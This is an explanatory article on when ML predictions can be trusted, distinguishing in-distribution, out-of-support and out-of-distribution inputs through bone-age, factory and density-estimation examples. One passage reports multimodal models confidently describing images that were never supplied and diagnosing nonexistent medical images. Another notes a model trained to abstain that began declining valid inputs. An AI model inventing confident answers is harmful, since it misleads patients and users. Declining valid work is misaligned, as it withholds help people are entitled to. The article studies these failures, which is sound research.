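# In-distribution, out-of-support and out-of-distribution inputs: when a model's predictions can be trusted

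## When is a prediction trustworthy, and what are a distribution and its support?

A machine-learning model turns an input into an output by a rule that its developers fitted to examples, and the output is reliable only for some inputs. Roughly, an input is *in-distribution* if the examples cover it, *out-of-support* if it is valid but of a kind the examples lack, and *out-of-distribution* if it is not valid for the task at all. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US government research centre, and their collaborators proposed this scheme in *PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2024) while working on ways to detect errors in models that predict a number. The scheme relies on a few ideas from probability theory and on a decision about what counts as an error.

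### A model that never declined

Radiologists estimate the maturity of a child's skeleton, the "bone age", from an X-ray of the left hand. In 2017 a neural network trained on 12,612 hand X-rays won a competition on this task run by the Radiological Society of North America. Its estimates differed from the radiologists' by 4.265 months on average. In *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?* (2021), Yi, Arun and colleagues gave the free web version 50 hand X-rays and 350 other images: elbows, chests, street numbers, faces, flowers, cars and houses, 50 of each. It returned a bone age for all 400 without any warning. Since the task is defined only for hand X-rays, the 350 other images were out-of-distribution in the narrow sense.

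X-rays of other body parts are more worrying inputs than a picture of a flower, because a hospital could plausibly mislabel one and the output would look normal. For the elbow X-rays, the average predicted age was 5.2 years, while the children's average age was 10.3. For chest X-rays from children aged one to five, the average prediction was 11.2 years, and 49 of the 50 predictions were above five. Yi and colleagues could compare the predictions only with calendar age, which differs somewhat from bone age, but hardly enough to explain a gap of five years.

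The application accepts any picture because it resizes each one to 500 by 500 pixels and runs the same arithmetic on the resulting numbers. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out that neural networks in general perform the same operation on unfamiliar input as on familiar input, so they answer just as fluently. For a model to reject an input, someone has to build that function separately.

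Larger models have the same problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked visual questions without supplying the images. They tested models that accept both text and images, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that did not exist, its common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A visual question with no image attached is again out-of-distribution in the narrow sense.

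### Loss and risk

A *predictor* is a function f that maps an input x to an output f(x). A *loss* ℓ(y, f(x)) is a non-negative number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer y. For bone age, the natural choice is the absolute error in months, |y − f(x)|.

The *average risk* of a predictor is its expected loss over inputs and answers as they occur in use:

average risk = E[ℓ(y, f(x))]

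The symbol E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The 4.265 months is an estimate of this quantity. A doctor with one X-ray on the screen needs a different one, the *pointwise risk*, which holds the input fixed and averages only over the answers that could go with it:

R(x) = E[ℓ(y, f(x)) | x]

The average risk can be low even when R(x) is very high for some input x. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 X-rays have a pointwise risk of 4 months and the remaining one has a risk of 60. The average risk is then 4.056 months, which is too close to 4 to reveal the five-year error. For the flower, R(x) is undefined, because a flower has no correct bone age to compare the prediction with.

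Pointwise risk is also much harder to measure. Most datasets hold one answer per input, and computing R(x) exactly would require the true joint distribution of inputs and answers. Thiagarajan and colleagues note that nobody has this distribution, so practical methods estimate R(x) using proxies.

### Distribution, density and support

A simpler example is a predictor that estimates a child's height from age alone. The data come from two schools, one with pupils aged 5 to 12 and the other with pupils aged 14 to 18. Each school has half of the children, and their ages are spread evenly within its range. We can picture age as a horizontal line.

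A *probability distribution* assigns a probability to every stretch of that line. Here the stretch from 5 to 12 has probability one half, the stretch from 14 to 18 has one half, and the stretch between them has zero. The *density* p(x) is the height of a curve above the line, and the area under the curve over any stretch equals the probability of that stretch. The density is about 0.071 per year of age over the younger school (one half divided by seven years), 0.125 over the older school, and zero everywhere else. Density is not itself a probability. At 9.3127 years the density is about 0.071, but the probability that a child is exactly that age, with no rounding, is zero, even though children do pass through it.

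The *support* is the region where the distribution puts its probability. More exactly, a point belongs to the support if every interval around it, however short, has a probability above zero. In the example, the support is ages 5 to 12 and 14 to 18. A 13-year-old also has a height to predict, but age 13 lies outside the support, so it is called an "out-of-support" input.

With a density, average risk can be written as a weighted sum of pointwise risks:

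average risk = ∫ p(x) R(x) dx

Where p(x) is zero, R(x) has no effect on the average. The predictor could be wrong by a metre at age 13 without changing its score on pupils from these two schools. Where p(x) is low but not zero, the input is inside the support, but its error barely affects the average. For example, *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination*, a validation of a rival program called BoneXpert, points out that the competition's X-rays include very few children under two, and that networks trained on such data may be less reliable at those ages.

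The training set is a finite sample from the distribution. If it contains 200 children, they make 200 dots on the line. Almost every new child will fall between dots, so being absent from the training set is a much weaker condition than being outside the support. An empty stretch among the dots can also occur by chance. Each child has about a 0.6% chance of falling in any given month of age at the younger school, so with 200 children there is a 30% chance that the month is empty by luck. The whole stretch from 12 to 14 could not plausibly be empty by luck. This is easy to see on a line, but not with images, which have thousands of dimensions.

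### Noise and missing knowledge

Even the best possible predictor of height from age will make errors, because children of the same age differ in height. For bone age, the answers themselves are also noisy. The most common method matches an X-ray to the nearest of about 30 standard images, and two readers using it can disagree by up to 3.17 years, according to *Retrospective Clinical Trial to Evaluate the Effectiveness of a New Tanner–Whitehouse-Based Bone Age Assessment Algorithm*.

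If the loss is the squared error, pointwise risk splits cleanly in two:

R(x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − m(x))²

Here m(x) is the true mean height at age x, and σ²(x) is the variance of heights around that mean. If the heights of ten-year-olds have a standard deviation of 6 cm and the prediction is 2 cm off the mean, the risk is 36 + 4 = 40. More ten-year-olds in the training data can reduce the 4 but not the 36.

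The noise, the 36, is called *aleatoric uncertainty*. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, and more data could remove it. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) call the 4 the *regret*, the excess of the predictor's risk over that of the best possible predictor, and show that common measures of epistemic uncertainty estimate it. To measure regret on real data, they needed many answers per input, so they used datasets such as one of 10,000 photographs with about fifty human labels each.

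They also built a one-dimensional problem with everything known. In one stretch the true curve oscillates fast with little noise, in another the training data are sparse, and in a third the noise is heavy. A rule that minimises risk rejects the noisy stretch, one that minimises regret rejects the places where the predictor is wrong, and one that detects unfamiliar inputs rejects the sparse stretch. Which inputs count as untrustworthy therefore depends on the purpose of rejecting them.

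How much of the uncertainty is epistemic and how much is aleatoric depends on the set-up. According to *JUCAL* (2026), collecting more samples reduces the epistemic part, while measuring more features per sample reduces the aleatoric part. For example, adding sex and the parents' heights to the inputs would remove some of that 36. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) therefore defines aleatoric uncertainty as what is irreducible *within a chosen modelling framework*, and reserves the stronger sense of "irreducible" for cases like radioactive decay. Researchers disagree about how to classify error from a poor choice of model, such as a straight line fitted to curved data. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that some call this error aleatoric because no amount of data removes it, while others don't because a better model would. Paplhám and colleagues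 include it in the regret.

"More data could remove it" is also conditional, because for inputs outside the support it depends on where the new data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All the training data are at 0, where the labels are coin flips, and a hidden bit fixes the label at 1. More draws at 0 give no information about that bit, but one observation at 1 reveals it. Likewise, ten thousand more pupils from the same two schools would include no 13-year-old, while a single class of 13-year-olds would fill the gap.

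### Failure, threshold and abstention

In classification, a failure is a wrong label. In regression, nearly every prediction is slightly off, so a failure is an error above some tolerance, which depends on the use. A bone age that is ten months off might be tolerable in a first check for delayed puberty, but the same error may be a failure for a surgeon planning an operation on a growth plate, who needs a more precise figure.

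A *failure detector* gives each prediction a score and compares that score with a *threshold*. If the score measures confidence, the system accepts predictions at or above the threshold and *abstains* on the rest, which means it withholds the prediction and passes the input to a person or another system. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe this as normal for deployed image classifiers. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for instance, the score is the highest class probability after calibration, and the least confident cases are deferred. That test used held-out smears from the same data, so its inputs were in-distribution.

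A detector can go wrong in two ways. In a *missed failure*, the system accepts a wrong prediction, and in a *false alarm*, it withholds a correct one. A stricter threshold reduces missed failures but increases false alarms, and the right balance depends on who handles the withheld cases. BoneXpert rejects about 0.4% of images, which adds little work for a radiologist. In LLNL's example, an airport luggage scanner evaluates each bag and moves on, so detection has to run without supervision.

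Models can also learn to abstain directly, with a similar drawback. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a training method that eliminated made-up answers to blank images. The remaining made-up answers involved genuine images of the right kind that were not the image the question was about, and the model also began declining some valid inputs. A blank image is out-of-distribution in the narrow sense, but a mismatched image is harder to classify because the picture is ordinary and only its pairing with the question is invalid.

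An *OOD detector* flags inputs unlike the training data, whether or not the prediction is wrong. It might flag a 13-year-old whose height the predictor gets right, but not an unusually tall ten-year-old whose height the predictor gets badly wrong. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) rightly criticize much of the OOD literature for stating the goal of catching failures and then testing only whether a method can spot outliers.

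### Two ways to grade a detector

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random failure as more suspect than a random correct prediction. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0.5 for a random ordering. OOD papers use the same measure to compare unfamiliar inputs with familiar ones, so an AUROC is hard to interpret unless you know which two groups it compares.

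*Coverage* is the share of predictions a system accepts, and *selective risk* is the average loss among those it accepts. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold for accepting predictions loosens.

Take five predictions, in order of confidence, and accept them one by one:

| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | correct | 20% | 0/1 = 0% |
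| 0.90 | correct | 40% | 0/2 = 0% |
| 0.80 | wrong | 60% | 1/3 ≈ 33% |
| 0.70 | correct | 80% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 = 40% |

A threshold of 0.85 gives no errors at 40% coverage. The area under the curve, computed as in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), is the mean of the five risks, about 0.197. The AUROC is 5/6 because five of the six pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction are in the right order.

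*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area gives too much weight to errors at the very top of the ranking. Moving the error in third place to first raises the area from 0.197 to 0.497. The paper's alternative divides the accepted errors by all predictions instead of only the accepted ones, and the same change then raises the mean from 0.16 to 0.24.

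## What are in-distribution, out-of-support and out-of-distribution inputs?

Thiagarajan and colleagues define the three kinds of input with two probabilities. Write X for the *input space*, the set of all inputs that are valid for the task, D for the training data, and x for a new input. Then x is

- *in-distribution* (ID) if P(x ∈ X) > 0 and P(x ∈ D) > 0,
- *out-of-support* (OOS) if P(x ∈ X) > 0 but P(x ∈ D) = 0,
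- *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if P(x ∈ X) = 0.

The first probability is that the input is valid, and the second is that it could have appeared in the training data. The scheme assumes that every training input is valid. A training set of hand X-rays that included an elbow would break that assumption.

### A flaw in the notation, and a repair

Read literally, these formulas fail for any input that varies continuously, such as a length, a temperature or a child's age. Any exact value of such an input has probability zero, as Valdenegro-Toro notes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026). So if P(x ∈ X) means the probability of drawing exactly x from the input space, it is zero for every x, and the formulas classify every input as OOD.

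P(x ∈ D) has the same problem. However many examples D contains, a new measurement falls between them, so no new input could be ID. Rounding measurements to finitely many values, as in a digital image, helps only a little. An exact image can then have a positive probability, but a new hand X-ray will practically never match a stored one pixel for pixel.

The intended meaning is still clear, because the paper also describes OOS in words, as the case where training and test sets have different supports within the same space. The repair is to replace the finite dataset with the distribution it came from, and exact points with small neighbourhoods. Let S be the *training support*, meaning the support of the training distribution, with balls around x in place of intervals when an input has several features. Then x is

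- ID if x ∈ S,
- OOS if x ∈ X but x ∉ S,
- OOD if x ∉ X.

Since S lies inside X, every input belongs to exactly one kind. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) uses the same ball-based definition of support and gives a technical condition under which a random draw lands in the support with probability 1. Ordinary spaces of numbers meet that condition, so a fresh draw from the training distribution will not be OOS.

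Some authors instead define the support as the set where the density is positive, as Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) do in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*. The two definitions can differ at the edge of the support. If widths are spread evenly between 0 and 2 cm, you can set the density at exactly 2 to zero or to a positive value without changing any probability, whereas every ball around 2 contains some training widths. Fang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating two supports as different only if the difference has non-zero probability.

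In the repaired version, whether an input is OOD depends only on the task, while whether it is OOS also depends on the training distribution. New training data can therefore turn an OOS input into an ID input, but an OOD input stays OOD unless someone redefines the task.

### A running example

A factory tests metal parts. The input x is a part's width in centimetres, and the valid widths are X = [0, 8]. The model has to predict a response that equals x² with no noise. The training distribution is uniform over its support, S = [0, 2] ∪ [3, 5].

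| Width x | In the input space? | In the training support? | Kind | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | ID | 1 |
| 2.5 | yes | no (a gap) | OOS | 6.25 |
| 7 | yes | no (a tail) | OOS | 49 |
| −3 | no | no | OOD | none |

The reading of −3 comes from a faulty sensor. A model that had learned to square its input would predict a response of 9 for a part with that width, but such a part can't exist. The part on the bench has a response, but we can't predict it from this reading.

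The widths 2.5 and 7 are both OOS, although 2.5 has training data on either side and 7 has it on one side only. Predictions in a gap between training points may still be unsafe. Thiagarajan and colleagues use a test function that shows why. It equals x² except between 2.25 and 3.01, where it equals x² − 20. At 2.5 the correct value is −13.75, while a smooth curve through the neighbouring data would pass near 6.25. If the training data skip that stretch, a model cannot learn about the drop from them.

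For their larger benchmarks, they made gaps and tails by withholding a band of responses rather than a band of inputs. The "gaps" training sets left out responses between the 30th and 60th percentiles, and the "tails" sets left out everything above the 70th. In the factory example, withholding a band of responses also withholds a band of widths, because the response rises steadily with the width. But in their house-price benchmark, two nearly identical houses could have prices on opposite sides of a cutoff. The withheld houses might then be well inside the support of the training inputs, so it is unclear how many of these test inputs are strictly OOS.

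### New combinations of familiar features

Suppose the parts also differ in material, and every training part up to 2 cm wide is steel while every one from 3 to 5 cm is aluminium. A steel part 4 cm wide has a familiar width and a familiar material, but the combination has zero probability under the training distribution. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) calls this case *out-of-combination*.

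Their definition uses the *marginal* distribution of a feature, which is its distribution ignoring all other features. If the input space is a product X₁ × X₂, each input is a pair (x₁, x₂). The pair is out-of-combination if x₁ lies in the support of the first training marginal and x₂ lies in the support of the second, but the pair lies outside the support of the joint training distribution. Every out-of-combination input is OOS, but the reverse does not hold. A steel part 7 cm wide is OOS but not out-of-combination, because no training part of any material is that wide.

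Researchers also study such inputs under the names combinatorial and compositional generalization, which *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) describes as predicting outcomes for combinations of features not observed together in training. In an example from *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), the training images show waterbirds on water and landbirds on both land and water, so the missing pair is a waterbird on land. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), the new input is a small blue cube, and the only condition is that its combination of size, shape and colour has probability zero in training. This condition needs no adjustment because the factors are discrete.

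A new pair can also be impossible. Suppose the second feature is the diameter of a hole drilled through the part. The training data might include parts 1 cm wide and holes 2 cm across, but nobody can drill a 2 cm hole through a 1 cm part. A record of such a part is OOD, even though each value appears in the training data. Defining the input space as every combination of width and diameter would wrongly class the record as out-of-combination.

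Out-of-combination inputs have their own name because a model can sometimes make correct predictions for them, under conditions that Netanyahu and colleagues describe. Their method, bilinear transduction, rewrites other out-of-support inputs as out-of-combination inputs.

### What other authors mean by the same words

Most papers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for any input from a distribution that differs from the training distribution. We can call this *OOD in the broad sense*. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize this definition because it lets people mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

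Whether an input is inside the training support depends on how you describe it. If you describe a compound by its list of elements, one unseen element puts it outside the support, but in a numerical representation the same compound may be close to compounds in the training data. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) evaluated models on more than 700 tests with chemistry or structural symmetry absent from the training data. In a numerical representation of the materials, most of these tests contained data from regions that the training data covered well. The tests on which models did poorly contained mainly materials outside those regions.

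Netanyahu and colleagues also use "out-of-distribution" for any difference between the training and test distributions. They grade the difference by the *density ratio*, which is how many times more probable an input is in deployment than in training. If the factory's orders change so that 90% of parts come from the range 3 to 5 and 10% from the range 0 to 2, the density goes from 0.25 per centimetre in both ranges to 0.45 in the upper range and 0.05 in the lower, so the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2. Netanyahu and colleagues call this in-support OOD. In the terms used above, it is an *in-support shift*, a change in how often inputs occur that adds no region the training data lacked, and each part is still ID.

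If the factory starts to make 7 cm parts, the ratio at that width is a positive number divided by zero, which is infinite. Netanyahu and colleagues call this case out-of-support and treat it as the most extreme form of OOD. Some shifts fall in between, with a ratio that has no upper limit even though deployment adds no new region. For example, if the training density at a width of x cm were 2x between 0 and 1 cm, and the deployment density were 1, the ratio would be 1/(2x), which is 50 at 0.01 cm and 500 at 0.001 cm.

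Their definition applies to a whole test distribution, so a single 7 cm part in a thousand is enough to meet it. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (Nzoyem, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the training and test supports must have nothing in common, so a batch of 1 cm and 7 cm parts would not qualify. Nzoyem also takes the support to be the range that a finite set of points covers. If "range" means everything between the smallest and largest training width, the gap at 2.5 cm counts as covered and only the tail is out of support. One of Nzoyem's two experiments tests a tail by training on air-quality sensor readings up to a threshold and testing on readings above it, so those test inputs are OOS.

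Fang and colleagues list four relations between the two supports: they match, the training support is wider, the test support is wider, or they partly overlap. They don't include Nzoyem's disjoint case. They then divide the test support into an "in-training" part and an "out-of-training" part, much like the division between ID and OOS. However, their supports consist of input-label pairs, so a familiar input with a label it never had in training also falls in the out-of-training part.

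Work on OOD detection mostly concerns classifiers and divides changes differently. *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer for each input the same, such as a change from natural images to cartoons. *Semantic shift* occurs when inputs belong to none of the classes the model knows, as when a cat-and-dog classifier is shown an aeroplane. Both examples come from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025). According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), semantic shift is the main target of detection, while researchers more often use covariate shift to test whether a model generalizes.

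Authors disagree about what to call the cartoon. *COOkeD* (2025) treats covariate-shifted inputs as ID because the classifier should still recognize a dog. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines OOD as everything in the input space outside the ID region and treats covariate shift as extending into regions that don't overlap with it, so the cartoon is OOD. As usually defined, covariate shift doesn't require inputs from a new region, and the factory's change in orders is an example. In the three-way scheme, the cartoon is OOS if cartoons are valid inputs but the training data has none, and OOD if the task covers only photographs. Valdenegro-Toro describes missing dog breeds as "holes" in the training set and counts them as OOD, along with ducks and houses. If the model is meant to handle all cats and dogs, the three-way scheme classes the missing breeds as OOS instead,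 and only the ducks and houses as OOD.

The terms *near OOD* and *far OOD* describe how similar an input is to the training data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Valdenegro-Toro lists the related photographs of CIFAR-100 as near and handwritten digits as far. *COOkeD* uses "near" for semantic shift alone and "far" for semantic shift combined with a strong covariate shift. Neither definition depends on whether an input is valid. For example, a sensor reading of −0.1 cm is OOD in the narrow sense even though it is only 0.1 cm from the training support, closer than the valid width of 7 cm, which is 2 cm away.

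Other fields use still more labels. In *Tropical Attention*, Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025) train networks to carry out algorithms and count three kinds of input as OOD: sequences longer than those in training, numbers of a size not seen in training, and inputs that an attacker has slightly altered. Longer sequences and larger numbers are OOS, since the algorithm has a correct answer for them. It is unclear which kind an altered input is, because a tiny change may or may not move it outside the support. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) adopts a distinction between *diversity shift*, where test data come from a region unseen in training, and *correlation shift*, where a misleading correlation in the training data changes or reverses. If 95% of the cows in the training photographs stood on grass and 5% on beaches, a test set with more beach cows would be an in-support shift. If none of the training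 cows stood on a beach, beach cows in the test set would be out-of-combination.

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) separate two problems that are both called OOD evaluation in document classification: documents of a known class from a new source, and documents that belong to none of the known classes. They audited RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Image-only models trained on it lost 16 to 28 percentage points of accuracy on documents from other sources. A page from a new source may still lie within the training support, so it is unclear which kind of input these documents are.

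| Source | Its term | Equivalent in the three-way scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu and colleagues | in-support out-of-distribution | in-support shift; each input is ID |
| Netanyahu and colleagues | out-of-support | a test distribution with at least some OOS inputs |
| Netanyahu and colleagues | out-of-combination | OOS, with each feature familiar on its own |
| Nzoyem | out-of-support | a test set of OOS inputs only; gaps may not count |
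| Fang and colleagues | out-of-training | OOS, or a familiar input with a new label |
| Yang and colleagues | covariate shift | in-support shift, OOS or OOD |
| Yang and colleagues | semantic shift | OOS or OOD, depending on the input space |
| *COOkeD* | in-distribution | ID, plus unfamiliar-looking inputs of known classes |
| *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* | out-of-distribution | OOS |
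| Valdenegro-Toro | out-of-distribution | OOS and OOD together |
| Valdenegro-Toro | near and far OOD | no fixed equivalent |
| Hashemi and colleagues | length and value generalization | OOS |
| *Rethinking GA2Ms* | diversity shift | OOS |
| *Rethinking GA2Ms* | correlation shift | in-support shift or out-of-combination |
| Larson and Leach | out-of-distribution | unclear for new sources; OOS or OOD for documents of no class |

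Semantic shift can make an input either OOS or OOD, depending on whether the new class is part of the task. If a classifier of skin diseases should handle any photograph of skin, a disease missing from its training data is OOS, even though the classifier has no label for it. An aeroplane is OOD for a classifier whose task is to tell cats from dogs.

### Changes that the three kinds leave out

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives three reasons why a predictor with a tiny training risk may fail in deployment: the inputs come from a region the training data didn't cover, the answers follow a different rule, or the model relies on a shortcut that worked only in the training data. The three-way scheme identifies the first problem but can miss the other two, because it classifies one input at a time without using the answer.

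It misses in-support shift for the same reason. When 90% of the factory's orders are for wide parts, no individual part is unusual, and you would have to count many parts to notice the change.

A change in the relation between inputs and answers is harder to notice. Suppose the supplier switches to a stiffer alloy and the response becomes 1.2x². A 4 cm part is still ID and the model still outputs 16, but the correct response is now 19.2. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this *concept shift*, meaning that the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same while the distribution of answers for a given input, p(y|x), changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls it "semantic shift", which conflicts with the use of that term for the appearance of new classes.

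"Label shift" causes similar confusion. In the safety paper, it means that the frequencies of the answers change while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. Valdenegro-Toro uses it to mean that the answers change while the distribution of inputs stays the same. His example is a cough, which suggested a different illness during the COVID-19 pandemic than it does now. If the distribution of symptoms is unchanged, this is a concept shift by the safety paper's definition.

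Recording one more feature can turn a changed relation into an OOS input. If the factory adds the alloy to each record, a 4 cm part in the new alloy no longer looks like other 4 cm parts in the data. It lies outside the training support, so a check on the input could in principle flag it.

The same limitation applies to sensor faults. A reading of −3 is easy to reject because no part has a negative width. But if the sensor reads 1.5 cm for a part that is 4 cm wide, the input is ID, so no check on the measured width alone can catch the error, and the model outputs 2.25 instead of 16.

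### The input space is a choice

For example, a model that counts animals in photographs might be trained only on photographs with at least one animal, then given a picture of a parked car. If the developers defined the input space as all photographs, the picture is a valid input with a correct count of zero, and it is OOS. If they defined the input space as only photographs of animals, perhaps because another program is supposed to remove the rest, the picture is OOD. The image, model and training data are the same in both cases, and only the definition of the input space differs.

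Two examples from Yang and colleagues show the same dependence. A food classifier should reject a selfie, because a selfie belongs to none of its categories. For a "not-hotdog detector", the correct answer for a selfie is "not a hotdog". This detector's input space is still limited, because its developers typically assume realistic images and no sketches, so a sketch of a hotdog would be OOD.

Some OOD inputs, like the aeroplane, have no correct answer, but others have one and are OOD because the developers chose to exclude them. For example, a part 9 cm wide has a response of 81 if the same law holds for it, but the factory set the limit at 8 cm.

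The choice of input space can leave the OOS or OOD category empty. If X includes every possible array of pixels, no image of the right format can be OOD, not even random static. If X is no larger than the training support, nothing can be OOS, and the scheme reduces to the usual division into ID and OOD. To keep all three categories, someone has to specify the input space separately from the training data. This is easy for a machined part, whose drawing lists the permitted widths, but harder for "animal photographs", because two careful people could disagree about whether a photo of a stuffed fox counts.

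## Can the edge of the training support be found in practice?

The people who define a task can write down its input space, but they usually have to infer the training support from data. An empty region in a finite sample may be a real gap in the support or just the result of chance, and they can't tell which from the sample alone.

### Real gaps and chance gaps

Suppose a region has probability p under the training distribution, and the n training examples are independent draws. Each draw misses the region with probability 1 − p, so

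probability that the region stays empty = (1 − p)ⁿ

In the factory, the density is 0.25 per centimetre inside the support, so a 0.004 cm range of widths there has probability 0.001. After 1,000 parts, the probability that none has a width in that range is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes about 3,000 parts to reduce this to 5%.

The support contains 1,000 such slices, so after 1,000 parts roughly 370 of them will be empty, although none is a real gap. The real gap from 2 to 3 cm adds another 250 empty slices. On a line it still stands out, because a 1 cm stretch with the same density as the rest would stay empty through 1,000 parts only about once in 10¹²⁵ tries.

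With more features, this stops working. If you divide each of six features into ten intervals, you get a million cells. Even if the distribution were spread evenly over them, a million examples would leave about 370,000 empty. With twenty features there are 10²⁰ cells, and a million examples can occupy at most one in 100 trillion.

The formula also works in reverse. If n draws all miss a region chosen beforehand, the region's probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 1,000 misses give a limit of about 0.3%. The limit never reaches zero, however many draws miss the region. The limit also doesn't apply to a region chosen because it looked empty, since nearly every sample leaves some region empty.

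A record of how the data were collected can sometimes show whether a gap in the sample is also a gap in the support, which the sample alone can't show. In the height data, for example, the gap at age 13 is real because neither school has 13-year-olds. Photographs gathered from the web rarely come with such a record, so any method for drawing the edge has to add an assumption about the space between the examples.

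### The convex hull

One option is to assume that the support is the *convex hull* of the training data, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every point. On a flat sheet, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. On a line, it is everything between the smallest and largest values, so the hull of the factory's training widths runs from about 0 to about 5 cm and wrongly includes the gap in those widths. Many authors call predictions inside the hull *interpolation* and predictions outside it *extrapolation*.

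In many dimensions the hull has the opposite fault, because it excludes almost every new input drawn from the training distribution. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

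*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that the volume of a high-dimensional object lies mostly near its boundary. The outermost 1% of a ball's radius holds 3% of its volume in three dimensions but 63% in 100 dimensions. A new point is therefore likely to be near the surface, with too few training points farther out to enclose it.

One might hope that images escape this problem because they vary in only a few ways. Balestriero and colleagues found that this doesn't help if the variation is curved. Data from a one-dimensional curve still needed exponentially many examples when the curve wound through many dimensions. They also tested real images using the features of ResNet-18, an image classifier that turns each picture into 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random and counted the test images that fell inside the hull of the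 training images:

| Test images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so they were in-distribution. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that accurate image models are always extrapolating, and that hull membership is therefore a poor guide to whether a prediction will be right.

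Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that earlier researchers had tested for hull membership in the wrong space. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then compressed the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve classification accuracy, and in that compressed space almost all the test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. With 16 numbers, about half did, and distance to the nearest training image predicted errors better than hull membership did. The networks tended to misclassify images far from any training image, even those inside the hull.

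*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) takes the stricter view that using a model outside the hull is extrapolation by definition, in pixel space or in feature space. Compression can also create a false impression of coverage. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and drew them in two dimensions with eight standard methods. In all eight drawings, some corners fell inside the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is more trustworthy than a drawing because the classifier still worked on the compressed data. But that check used only in-distribution images, and the compression might move unfamiliar images into the hull too. Both sides reject the hull as a measure of familiarity.

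### Estimated density

Another approach is to estimate the density of the training distribution and draw the edge where it reaches zero. A *generative model* learns the distribution of its training data, and many such models can compute a density for any input, usually called its *likelihood*. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* that a model of the true distribution would give a log-density of minus infinity to any input outside the support. But deep generative models spread some probability over the whole input space, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) note in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, so in practice developers choose a threshold instead.

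The true distribution might also have positive density everywhere. Le Lan and Dinh observe that even the slightest Gaussian (bell-curve) noise in the images makes the density positive for every possible array of pixels, so strictly speaking, no image would be out-of-support. A usable edge has to be a threshold below which inputs are too improbable to matter, and someone has to choose that threshold.

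Density thresholds can also fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 dimensions of each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, which makes the density of the house numbers about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher. The house numbers are OOD in the narrow sense for a classifier of animals and vehicles, yet a density threshold would reject CIFAR-10 images before it rejected them.

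Two other types of generative model had the same problem, as did models trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers, so the effect was not symmetric.

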